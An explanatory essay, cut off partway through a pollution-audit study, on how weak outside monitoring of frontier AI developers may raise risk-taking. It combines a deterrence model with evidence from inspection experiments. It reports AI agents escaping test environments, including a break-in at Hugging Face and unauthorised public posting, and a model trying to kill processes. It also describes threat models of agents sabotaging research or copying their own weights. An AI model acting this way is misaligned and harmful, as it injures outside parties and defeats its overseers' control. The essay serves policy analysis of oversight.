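# How weak external monitoring affects risk-taking in AI development and testing

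## Who can see what an AI developer does before release

External monitoring of AI development means that people the developer does not control, such as regulators, auditors and independent researchers, observe its work. It matters most for frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train some of the most capable AI models in existence. These companies train, test and use their models for weeks or months before customers get access, and few outsiders can see that work. Some failures during this period would harm other people more than the company. As with pollution and industrial safety, this raises the question of whether a company takes more risk when others bear the damage and outsiders are unlikely to notice.

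### Training, evaluation and internal deployment

In the first phase of training, a program feeds a model very large amounts of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Many of these tasks require the model to work as an agent, taking actions with software tools over many steps. The agent writes and runs code inside a test environment, a computer system meant to isolate it from outside systems. A model can therefore take actions, including bad ones, before its training ends.

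Before release, a developer can record almost everything about a model, including the data, the scores, saved copies of the weights, and each thing the model wrote or did. The developer decides how much to keep and whether anyone reads it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it used the time partly to extend its monitoring systems to more of this work, so the earlier coverage must have had gaps. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* reported that the additions included better log collection and a monitor that runs on every token, or word fragment, that the model produces. Outsiders see none of this directly and often learn of a training run only when the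 company announces the finished model. A run that merely produces a poor model wastes the developer's own computing and staff time, but an agent that gets out of its test environment or a thief who copies the weights may harm people who had no part in the work.

Evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, overlaps with training and continues after it. The developer holds the full results and publishes a selection. A handful of outside organisations also run tests, at the company's invitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's grading of nine AI companies, Meta gave outside evaluators access to several variants of its model Muse Spark before release. Such access can be limited. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had days where they once had weeks, and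 that researchers often shared a single connection with a cap on its use. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. Unlike a wrong test score, a test of hacking ability can cause immediate harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

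*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Internal deployment can come before a public release or replace it. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before customers had it. Staff use these systems to write code, analyse experiments and, increasingly, help build the next model.

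The system that staff use may differ a good deal from the one that customers later get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. The filters, instructions and reviews that a company applies to its customers' AI systems may be weaker or absent for internal ones. The developer can log every session, but outsiders don't have the user complaints, research findings and press coverage that follow a public release. Recent state laws require large developers to send regulators summaries of these risks, but not the test data behind them. If an internal agent deletes an employee's files, the company bears the loss, but the same agent could also reach servers outside the company.

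Much of this account is inferred. Stix and colleagues call their description of weaker internal safeguards speculative, and they found no public evidence about what permissions companies grant. Later disclosures, nearly all from the companies themselves, have provided some of the missing information.

### Strong inside, weak outside, and the reverse

Internal monitoring is the developer's own observation of its AI systems and staff. A company can do this well while showing outsiders very little. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it logs all inputs and outputs from internal use, keeps them for at least 30 days, analyses them for abnormal activity and monitors suspicious outputs live. These answers are self-reported, and Z.ai has published no plan for this monitoring.

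Meta let outside testers in early, but its public account of internal monitoring is general. It promises to regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to report to authorities "as appropriate". OpenAI has published more. It uses a separate AI model to read the full history of its standard internal coding agents' sessions, including their written reasoning, and to alert the company to actions that may conflict with the user's intent or with security rules. The institute found no public plan for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Its reviewers could grade only what companies published or told them, so a low grade may reflect either secrecy or neglect.

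Internal logs and outside observers affect a developer's incentives differently. With good logs, a company can learn that something went wrong and is better able to prevent a repeat. But logs do not make it bear the consequences of external harm, the part of a failure's damage that falls on other people, because the company can keep them to itself. An outside observer can involve regulators, courts or customers, but usually needs the logs too, because an auditor has little to examine at a company that kept none.

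Internal monitoring has a weakness too. Anthropic has promised to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems analyse them. But the Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic also concedes that AI systems will do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that their capacity for deception could compromise those assessments.

### Why a review just before release comes late

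Most outside testing has focused on the period just before a model's public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that this is not enough. The argument carries some weight as self-criticism, since METR had run such tests itself. METR points out that cars are crash-tested and toys are checked for choking hazards before sale because the main danger is to the buyer, whereas a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. This could happen in three ways before a pre-release review takes place: someone can steal the weights, employees can secretly misuse the model, or an agent can pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights elsewhere, during internal use or even during training.

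METR argues that a company can end the risk from customers by withdrawing a model from public use, and the risk from staff by stopping internal use. But stopping training does not end the risk of theft, which lasts as long as the weights exist and security is poor. METR still regards pre-release testing as necessary, and wants developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

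When METR published this argument, it gave reasoning but no cases. The 2026 incidents provide cases for the part about agents, and companies have moved some way towards the conclusion. OpenAI now accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability. Companies still differ on when outside testing happens. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, one company said outside tests had finished before broad internal deployment, and another said they had finished after it. The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

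A company may be less careful with an AI system its own staff use than with one it releases to customers. Stix and colleagues point out that safety work before a public release protects the company's reputation and improves the product, and that both motives are weaker when only its own staff use the system. Safeguards also tend to reduce what a model can do, which gives researchers in a hurry a reason to remove them. The company may then discover the system's faults when they cause problems for its staff.

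Moving the review earlier would not fully solve the problem. Kwon and Casper observe that an internal system has no release date to schedule a review around. Staff retrain it on company code, connect it to new tools and split it into variants, so a system that passed a test in January may be considerably more capable by March, without any single change being large enough to trigger another review. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a similar gap from a legal perspective: companies disclose so little that checking their safety claims is left to the companies themselves or to evaluators under contract to test the final product.

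### A car on company grounds, a pathogen in a laboratory

The essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* likens AI to a new pathogen, which can escape the laboratory studying it, so the laboratory has to control air pressure and much else. A car maker, by contrast, can drive a faulty prototype around its own campus without harming pedestrians outside.

The car comparison assumes that damage stays where the machine is. That assumption holds well enough for some AI work, such as work on a small model with no network connection and weights that nobody would bother to steal. It no longer holds once an agent can reach the internet or the weights are valuable.

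The pathogen comparison works best for theft, because a developer cannot recall model weights once a thief has copied them. Elsewhere it overstates the danger. A large model needs expensive hardware to run, most misbehaviour by agents ends when somebody stops the process, and the developer controls part of the risk through the permissions it grants. The comparison understates the danger in one respect. AI companies use their models to write security code, including code that protects the systems the models run on, while a pathogen plays no part in building its own containment.

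A reader of the essay proposed a test plane as the comparison instead of a pathogen. Engineers can test the parts separately, but eventually the whole aircraft has to fly, and it can then damage what is below. This comparison fits most agent tests better, since the harm is real but limited and the test serves a purpose. The essay's author replied that the pathogen was meant to convey a breach of containment that nobody can repair. The plane comparison is also misleading about monitoring, because everyone can see a crash, whereas the victim of a break-in by an AI agent may not know whose agent it was, or even that an agent was involved.

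### Who pays for a failed experiment

Whether weak monitoring matters depends on who bears the cost of a failure.

Many failures do little harm to anyone. In one trial at OpenAI, a model found its commands hanging and tried to end every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out. If it had worked, the likely result would have been some lost computation and a restart. Failures like this make experiments useful, and outside scrutiny that punished them would slow learning without protecting anyone.

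Other failures do little harm to the developer and much more to others. The Hugging Face break-in directly harmed a company that had no part in the test. OpenAI also suffered a setback afterwards, as it gave the incident as one of its reasons for slowing its training. If nobody had traced the attack, OpenAI might have suffered almost no harm. The harm to the developer from such a failure therefore depends on the detection probability, the chance that outsiders discover the failure and trace it to the company responsible.

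If a frontier model's weights are stolen, the developer loses an asset it spent a great deal to build, possibly to a competitor, and the public is exposed to whatever the thief does with the weights. The developer therefore has its own incentive to invest in security, even without outside monitoring. But that incentive reflects only its own potential loss, and the harm to others could be far larger.

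### The claim and its rivals

The claim is that weaker external monitoring would cause an AI developer to take more risks, even if the developer, its model and its market stayed the same. Detection would be less likely, so the developer would expect to pay for less of the harm it might do to others, and would run riskier experiments or spend less on precautions. The claim is strongest where failures do little harm to the developer but serious harm to others.

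The effect of weak monitoring on risk-taking is hard to test because monitoring also determines which failures people hear about. A closely watched company may have more known incidents than a secretive one that takes greater risks. Four other explanations can account for a risky experiment that goes wrong.

Inexperience is the simplest explanation for carelessness. Agents that work alone for hours or days are new, and staff may not know what precautions they need. Staff may also know of a hazard but honestly underestimate it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model the company built for very long tasks, supports both explanations. Earlier models stopped when they met the limits of their test environment, but this one often kept trying, and OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the behaviour. If ignorance or optimism is the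 cause, outside observers help by contributing knowledge, and the threat of exposure adds little. In principle, misjudgment can be distinguished from a response to weak monitoring, because a developer that misjudges risk should be about as careless with its own property as with other people's, while one that responds to weak monitoring should guard its own property better.

The effects of competition are hard to separate from those of weak monitoring. Kierans and colleagues hold that rivalry pushes companies to advance capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work, which could happen however closely the companies are monitored. But Stix and colleagues expect the same rivalry to make companies more secretive, since hiding their best systems keeps competitors from using them. Competitive pressure and secrecy would then rise together, and an observer who saw more risk-taking could not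 easily tell which had caused it.

The remaining rival explanation is that some tests must be risky to be informative. OpenAI makes this case for its long-running model, arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company has to try a model in limited, monitored use and be ready to stop. In one evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it got past the limits of its test environment and also posted them to a public code repository. After incidents of this kind, OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new evaluations from what it had seen, added a monitor that follows a whole session and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

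The public posting did little harm, and other participants in the benchmark even adopted the model's method. But this is the company's own account, and it justifies only part of the risk. OpenAI had to let the model run for long periods to learn how it behaved over them, but it did not need a test environment with a way out to the internet. Inexperience, misjudgment, haste and weak outside scrutiny all remain possible explanations for that gap.

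## How the chance of being caught changes a developer's choice

A developer deciding how carefully to run an experiment can compare what it would save by taking less care with what it would lose from a failure. Some of those losses occur only if outsiders find out, so the decision depends partly on external monitoring. Economists developed this reasoning for criminals, polluters and manufacturers long before anyone applied it to AI.

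### A careful test and a quick one

Suppose a developer wants to know how well a new agent can break into computer systems. It can run a careful test, after its engineers have checked the test environment for routes to the internet, or a quick test without that check. Six quantities describe the choice:

- c is the extra cost of the careful test, in staff time, computing and delay.
- d is the amount by which the quick test raises the chance of a failure.
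- L is the developer's own direct loss from a failure, such as ruined work and repairs.
- H is the external harm.
- p is the detection probability.
- F is the penalty the developer pays if outsiders trace the failure to it.

The quick test saves the developer c for certain. In return, the developer accepts an extra expected cost of d(L + pF). If it cares only about money and treats a gamble as worth its average, it chooses the quick test when

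c > d(L + pF).

For everyone taken together, the harm counts in full whether or not anybody traces it. The penalty drops out, because it only moves money from the developer to a government or a victim. Society therefore prefers the quick test only when

c > d(L + H).

The two conditions differ only in that the developer counts pF where society counts H. If pF is smaller than H, the developer will run some tests quickly that it should have run carefully.

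Polinsky and Shavell (2005) showed in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that when detection is certain, a fine equal to the harm leads people to commit a harmful act only if their gain exceeds the harm. In their analysis, the gain can be the money a firm saves by leaving out a precaution, which is c in this example.

Detection is far from certain in AI development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers keep much of what they know about safety problems undisclosed. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of p, the chance of being caught, so the numbers below are invented.

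Suppose a careful test costs $2 million more than a quick one, and the quick test raises the chance of failure by 5 percentage points. A failure costs the developer $5 million and other people $100 million, and the penalty equals the harm to other people. The extra risk has an expected cost to society of 0.05 × $105 million, or $5.25 million, so the careful test is well worth the extra $2 million. Whether it is worth it to the developer depends on p, the chance of being caught.

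| Detection probability | Expected cost of the extra risk to the developer | Cheaper test for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.25 million | Quick |
| 0.1 | $0.75 million | Quick |
| 0.35 | $2 million | Equal |
| 0.5 | $2.75 million | Careful |
| 1 | $5.25 million | Careful |

In this example, the developer saves money with the quick test whenever p is below 0.35, even though the law nominally holds it liable for all the harm. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore doesn't change the developer's decision, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 does. Across many developers with different costs, each rise in p would change some decisions.

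### Larger penalties for the failures that outsiders trace

A government that cannot raise p could raise F instead. At p = 0.1, the penalty has to exceed $350 million before the careful test becomes cheaper for the developer. A penalty just above that would change this decision, but it would not make the developer pay for all the harm it risks. If outsiders trace one failure in ten, the penalty for that one has to cover the harm from all ten, so it has to be $100 million divided by 0.1, or $1 billion.

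The difference matters when the careful test costs more. If it cost an extra $4 million, it would still be worthwhile for society, but a developer facing a $350 million penalty would not pay for it. With a penalty of $1 billion, the developer's expected cost matches society's $5.25 million, so it chooses correctly whatever the careful test costs. A penalty of $2 billion would be too high, because the developer would spend up to $10.25 million to avoid a risk that costs society $5.25 million.

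Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls this rule the multiplier principle: the penalty should equal the harm multiplied by one over the probability of punishment. He traces it to the eighteenth-century writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. Its modern form owes much to the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary. In his account, people can become offenders because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, even if their motives do not.

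Becker also considered what it costs to catch offenders. If they respond only to the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty, a government can halve the probability, double the penalty, and save money on police and courts without any increase in crime. Taken to its limit, the argument implies almost no monitoring and enormous penalties. In the example, outsiders could trace one failure in a hundred, and the developer would pay $10 billion for it.

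Thirty years later, Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, applied the multiplier to lawsuits. They argued that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. By the same logic, Calandrillo (2012) argued that a defendant who has previously escaped liability should pay extra even if it did nothing outrageous, and that outrage alone is a poor reason for a huge award.

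American courts have not followed this advice. In *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, Sharkey (2013) concluded that the US Supreme Court has almost entirely rejected the economic rationale and increasingly treats punitive damages as retribution, although state courts and legislatures keep some freedom to pursue deterrence. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely go far beyond a single-digit multiple of compensation. That limit would allow the tenfold total at p = 0.1 but not the hundredfold total at p = 0.01.

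Juries may struggle with the arithmetic too. *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics* describes an experiment in which 353 people eligible for jury service applied such formulas to a series of legal cases. Few reached the right figure, and many dropped the formula after hearing a number from the plaintiff's lawyer or media coverage of similar awards. A very large penalty may also exceed what a developer can pay. For these reasons, a higher penalty is an imperfect substitute for better detection.

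### Cheaper ways to change the decision

The multiplier is not always necessary. If a rule clearly requires the careful test, and developers that comply are sure to pay no penalty, the penalty only has to be large enough to make compliance cheaper than violation. As Craswell explains, a larger penalty would then do no damage, because everyone can avoid it by obeying the rule. This argument depends on regulators having set the right standard and courts applying it without error, and neither is easy when AI testing is changing so quickly.

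A regulator could also penalise the skipped check itself, whether or not a failure follows. In the example, the quick test saves the developer $2 million and adds $0.25 million to its own expected losses, for a net gain of $1.75 million. If an inspector has a one-in-ten chance of noticing that nobody checked the test environment, a fine of a little over $17.5 million removes that gain. This is a twentieth of the $350 million needed when the penalty applies only to failures that outsiders trace. The fine can be smaller because most quick tests do not fail, so a penalty for failure leaves most developers that skip the check unpunished. However, the inspector must be able to tell a careful test from a quick one.

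Deterrence also changes if the chance of punishment depends on how the developer behaved. Suppose that the careful test fails 5 per cent of the time and the quick test 10 per cent, and that outsiders trace a failure with probability 0.1 after the careful test but 0.2 after the quick one, perhaps because sloppy work leaves more traces. Taking care then lowers both the developer's chance of failing and its chance of being traced if it fails. A penalty of about $117 million is enough to make it choose the careful test, a third of the penalty needed when p is 0.1 for both tests. This is why Craswell finds that a single multiplier for all defendants should usually be lower than the traditional one.

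### Catching a failure and stopping one

The monitoring discussed so far works only by changing what the developer expects. An auditor who reads the logs six months after a break-in cannot undo it, but the audit affects the next test because the developer knows that someone may read those logs too. Other monitoring stops a failure while it is happening. Someone who notices an agent scanning an outside server and cuts its connection reduces H directly, even if the developer's attitude to risk doesn't change.

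Raising p and limiting the harm from failures can save very different amounts. If the failure rate is 5 per cent with the careful test and 10 per cent with the quick one, raising p enough to make the developer switch to the careful test cuts expected losses by $5.25 million per test. The careful test costs $2 million, so society saves $3.25 million per test on average. If the developer instead keeps running the quick test, but a monitor reliably stops failures early and cuts the external harm from $100 million to $20 million, society saves 10 per cent of $80 million, or $8 million per test on average, before the cost of the monitor.

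By allowing a test to be stopped early, a live monitor can make a fast experiment acceptable that would otherwise be reckless. In this example, the quick test becomes the better choice once external harm (H) falls below $35 million. At $20 million, its extra risk costs society only $1.25 million, so paying $2 million to avoid that risk would be wasteful.

But if the monitor catches only half of the failures early, the average external harm is $60 million and the careful test is worth its price again. A developer that overestimated its monitor would still choose the quick test, and would have little reason to correct the mistake if others bore most of the resulting harm.

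The developer's own staff can stop a failure early, as OpenAI's session monitor is meant to do. This protects people outside the company but does not make outsiders more likely to detect the failure. An outside auditor who sees only records makes detection more likely but cannot stop a failure early. An outsider with live access and the power to halt a test could do both, so the number of outside monitors is of little use without a description of what they can see and do.

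### Reputation, conscience and staff who do no sums

A common objection is that developers have far more to lose than L suggests, because customers may leave and engineers may resign after a serious failure. At p = 0.1 in the original example, the developer would choose the careful test under existing law if its own loss from a failure exceeded $30 million instead of $5 million.

Part of that loss occurs even if no outsider learns of the failure. Staff who learn that their experiment hurt someone may feel ashamed, argue for a slower pace or leave. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that the values of employees and leaders may produce more safety research than corporate incentives would predict, and notes that the founders of the three leading AI companies at the time were motivated in part by reducing large-scale risks from AI. A developer with such values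 would be more careful than one that cared only about money, at any level of monitoring.

Loss of reputation with customers and the public is different, because it normally happens only if they find out. In the formula, it is therefore added to F and multiplied by p. If one failure in ten is traced to the developer, the damage to its reputation would have to exceed $250 million, on top of the $100 million penalty, to change the choice. That is quite possible for a company worth many billions, so reputation could well be enough in some cases. But concern for reputation weakens as monitoring weakens, so it cannot fully replace monitoring. Stix and colleagues pointed out that it is also a weaker motive for systems that only the company's own staff use.

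Nobody in a laboratory multiplies d by p before starting a test. Becker anticipated this objection and wrote that his approach did not assume "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation" or other caricatures of economic theory. The argument depends only on a tendency. Managers who skip a check usually finish sooner, and if nothing happens to them afterwards, they are likely to skip it again. This habit can form without anyone intending to put strangers at risk, and competition between companies can strengthen it.

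The predictions change when we account for the fact that a developer acts on its belief about p, a point Craswell makes in a footnote. A developer that wrongly thinks outsiders will trace half its failures takes care, while one that has never heard of anyone being caught may not, even with inspectors at work. Publicity about detected failures can therefore change behaviour even if the true detection rate stays the same.

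The person who chooses the test seldom pays the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell observed in their work on punitive damages that large awards against corporations often fall on shareholders and customers instead of the employees at fault. An engineer who saves three weeks by running the quick test gets credit for the early result, while a fine two years later comes out of the company's accounts. The penalty reaches the engineer only if managers pass it on through budgets, reviews or dismissals.

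A developer's attitude to risk also affects its choice. In the simple formula, a 10 per cent chance of paying $350 million deters as much as a 35 per cent chance of paying $100 million. A cautious company would fear the first more, and one whose leaders enjoy a gamble would fear it less. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment, and early statistical work on seven serious crimes in the United States suggested the same. That work covered crimes such as burglary and robbery, however, and field experiments with inspectors and auditors are needed to learn how companies respond.

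Punishment may also affect behaviour in ways that depend little on its size. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, argued that when courts express indignation, they signal commitment and coordinate what people expect of one another. A single well-known case might then establish a norm among AI engineers against testing a hacking agent with an open route to the internet. The formula has no term for this, so it probably understates the effect of some penalties.

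### Experiments that harm nobody else

If H is zero, the developer's condition without any penalty is the same as society's. The developer bears the whole loss from a failure, so it has every reason to weigh that loss properly. Outside monitoring would take up inspectors' and the developer's time without correcting anything.

Monitoring can even do harm if outsiders punish failures that hurt nobody. With the earlier numbers, but zero external harm, a detection probability of 0.5 and a penalty still set at $100 million, the developer would spend $2 million on the careful test. Apart from the penalty, the test would prevent an expected loss of only $0.25 million.

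Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, summarises Becker's argument that both crime and fighting it cause losses, so total losses are lowest at some level of crime above zero. The same reasoning suggests monitoring AI tests lightly and letting small failures pass when they stay inside the developer's own machines.

Deciding which experiments belong in this group is harder. H is the harm one could expect before the test, not the harm that followed. Polinsky and Shavell's enforcement theory also uses the expected value of uncertain harm. If an agent gets onto the internet and happens to do nothing, that is a near miss and does not show that the test was safe. To estimate H, outsiders would need to know what the agent could reach and what it could do there, and the developer usually has that information first.

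### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Requiring developers to disclose the risks they find can raise p only for risks they know about, and developers decide how much to find out. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed what happens when a duty to disclose puts a developer at a disadvantage for knowing about a risk.

In their analysis, a firm does not know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good findings and withholds bad ones. Customers grow suspicious of silent firms but cannot tell whether a firm found something bad or never looked, so silence hurts sales less than disclosing bad findings would. If disclosure is compulsory, the firm must publish bad findings too, and its sales fall when it does. Information is then worth less to firms, and fewer pay for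 it.

In a hypothetical case, a safety test costs a developer $1 million and is equally likely to give a good or a bad result. Publishing a good result would bring in $4 million of extra business, and publishing a bad one would lose $3 million. If the developer is free to stay silent about a bad result, it expects the test to bring in $2 million, so it runs the test. If it must publish every result, it expects only $0.5 million, which is less than the test costs, so it doesn't run the test and the public gets no result, good or bad.

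Even so, Polinsky and Shavell found that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall. Compulsory disclosure gives customers everything that firms know, but firms gather more information when they can withhold some of it. Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), favoured compulsory disclosure for sellers because the freedom to stay silent gave people too much reason to gather information. Which result applies depends largely on whether firms would otherwise investigate too little or too much. In Polinsky and Shavell's 2010 analysis, firms usually investigate too little under compulsory disclosure because they cannot capture all the benefit that information brings to their customers. In one standard case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as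 to society.

The argument also holds only under certain conditions, and AI development meets some of them better than others.

Whether a duty to disclose findings discourages a developer from looking for risks depends partly on the liability rule. It does if firms do not have to pay for the harm they cause. It also does if they pay only when negligent, because in this analysis firms take enough care to avoid all negligence claims. Under strict liability, where a firm pays regardless of care, customers know they will be compensated and stop worrying about the risk, so a duty to disclose makes no difference. This result assumes that victims collect compensation, but the victim of an AI test is often a stranger who may never learn which company was responsible. A published finding could then lead to claims that nobody would otherwise have brought, which would again give the developer a reason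 not to look.

Another condition is that regulators cannot dictate exactly what a firm must investigate. If they could, Polinsky and Shavell note, a disclosure duty would have no such side effect. Regulators do dictate some tests. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An AI regulator could likewise require a specific evaluation of hacking ability, but it could not list every behaviour worth looking for, and a developer would still decide how hard to look beyond the list.

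The analysis also assumes that firms learn how dangerous a product is but do not use the knowledge to make it safer, although repair is one of the main reasons to test an AI system. If a bad result in the invented case also let the developer fix a fault that would have cost it $2 million, the value of the test under compulsory disclosure would rise to $1.5 million, and the developer would run it after all. Disclosure duties should therefore most discourage tests that reveal dangers that affect only other people, which are the tests the public most needs, and least discourage tests that protect the developer itself.

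Writers on AI policy have described a similar reluctance to share. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which covers AI abilities with both useful and harmful applications, lists reasons why companies may not report evaluation results to government: officials might leak trade secrets, and a result could itself expose the company to enforcement, for example if a model worked out classified information. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers may hold back the results of stress tests, or deliberate attempts to get past safeguards, if the results show weak protection. Both accounts concern developers that have already run the test. If the law requires developers to share results, they can still avoid bad news by not running the test. How often AI developers skip tests for this reason is unknown.

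A developer can also run the test but keep poor records. Suppose again that the careful test fails 5 per cent of the time and the quick test 10 per cent. This time, a developer who runs the careful test keeps full logs, and outsiders trace its failures with probability 0.2. A developer who runs the quick test keeps almost no logs, which lowers that probability to 0.1. The expected penalty is then 1 per cent of F for both tests, so raising F gives the developer no reason to choose the careful one. A regulator would have to penalise missing logs separately.

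Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) proposed safe harbours, rules that limit the liability of those who report a risk, and warned that without them companies may have strong reasons to suppress information. But a penalty low enough to encourage reporting may be too low to encourage careful testing. At p = 0.1 and F = $100 million, a developer that hides a failure expects to pay $10 million, so it will report the failure only if the reduced penalty is lower than that. If every failure carried a penalty that small, the developer would not choose the careful test. Better outside detection would ease this conflict. At p = 0.4, hiding a failure costs $40 million on average, so a reduced penalty of $38 million would be low enough to encourage reporting and still high enough to make the careful test cheaper.

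Another option is to keep outside reviews completely confidential. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this may make developers more willing to admit assessors. A confidential review would do little to help victims trace a failure, but an assessor with the authority to stop a dangerous test could still reduce the harm to them.

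## What experiments with inspectors and auditors found

Reports of AI incidents cannot show whether weak external monitoring encourages risk, because nobody can observe how the same developer would have behaved under closer monitoring. Developers that accept outside monitoring may also differ from the rest in experience or in their leaders' values. Experiments can avoid this problem. If a regulator randomly chooses which firms to inspect, the inspected and uninspected firms should be alike on average in everything except the inspections, which are then the likely cause of any large difference later. Researchers have studied such random inspections in workplace safety and pollution control, where regulators oversee hundreds or thousands of similar sites.

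Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, told a committee of the US Congress that ordinary safety records can be misleading in several ways. About half of the inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts follow a complaint or an accident, so inspected workplaces often have more injuries than others, although the inspectors did not cause them. Injury rates also tend to fall back after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector comes.

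Inspectors can make an industry look more dangerous, because they often find gaps in a firm's injury log and order it to keep a fuller one. In the late 1980s, OSHA imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. An AI developer could likewise report more incidents if it were monitored more closely.

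### Safety inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. In a paper in *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 others, all single-site firms. They matched each inspected firm to one in the same industry and part of the state. If several qualified, they chose the one with the closest number of employees. They counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work, rather than injuries in firms' logs, because an inspection gives a firm no new reason to record those claims differently.

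The inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the matched firms, and the cost of their injuries was 26 per cent lower. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from about 2 per cent to more than 15 per cent for the reduction in injuries, and from about 8 per cent to at least 40 per cent for the reduction in their cost. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

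Levine and his co-authors also looked for the economic damage that OSHA's critics expected. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had disappeared, against 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Employment, payroll, sales and credit ratings showed no significant change either. But the sales data were consistent with anything from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of business.

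The study was less controlled than the clinical trial Levine likened it to, because the researchers had to build the comparison group themselves, without the list of firms from which Cal/OSHA had drawn. That group may have included firms that were picked in the lottery but that inspectors decided to skip. For this reason, a U.S. Department of Labor review rated the causal evidence as moderate, although injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections.

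The same researchers later studied a much larger federal lottery and found a smaller effect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, covers 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates that OSHA entered in lotteries between 2001 and 2010. The workplaces OSHA drew had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, averaged over that year and the next three. OSHA visited about 80 per cent of them, and Arnold Ventures put the effect of a visit at 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries. The result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a quarter of the workplaces OSHA did not draw were inspected within three years anyway, which probably hid part of the effect. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so if the effect is real, the agency spent a little over $4,000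 for each serious injury avoided.

The federal trial had a true control group and about sixteen times as many workplaces as the Californian study, so its estimate deserves more weight, though the two studies counted different kinds of injury. Most earlier research without random assignment found that injuries fell after OSHA inspections, but several older studies found no link.

These results are only partly a test of deterrence. An employer already pays for some of its workers' injuries, through insurance and lost working time. Levine estimated, with many assumptions, that one inspection in California saved the employer and its insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. If that is roughly right, many firms had probably been neglecting precautions that would have saved them money, and inspectors may have helped mainly by pointing out hazards. Levine listed information from the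 inspector and greater awareness of safety among the possible reasons for the improvement. If inspections helped in this way, the results point to inexperience, one of the rival explanations for careless AI testing, more than to weak deterrence.

The California study measured what happened after a visit, but not whether firms that nobody visited took more care because an inspector might come, an effect that deterrence theory predicts.

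### Who pays the pollution auditor

Pollution is closer to the problem of external harm, because much of the damage falls on people outside the factory. Since 1996, the western Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence over a false report. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

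In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) described a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers and the board changed four things:

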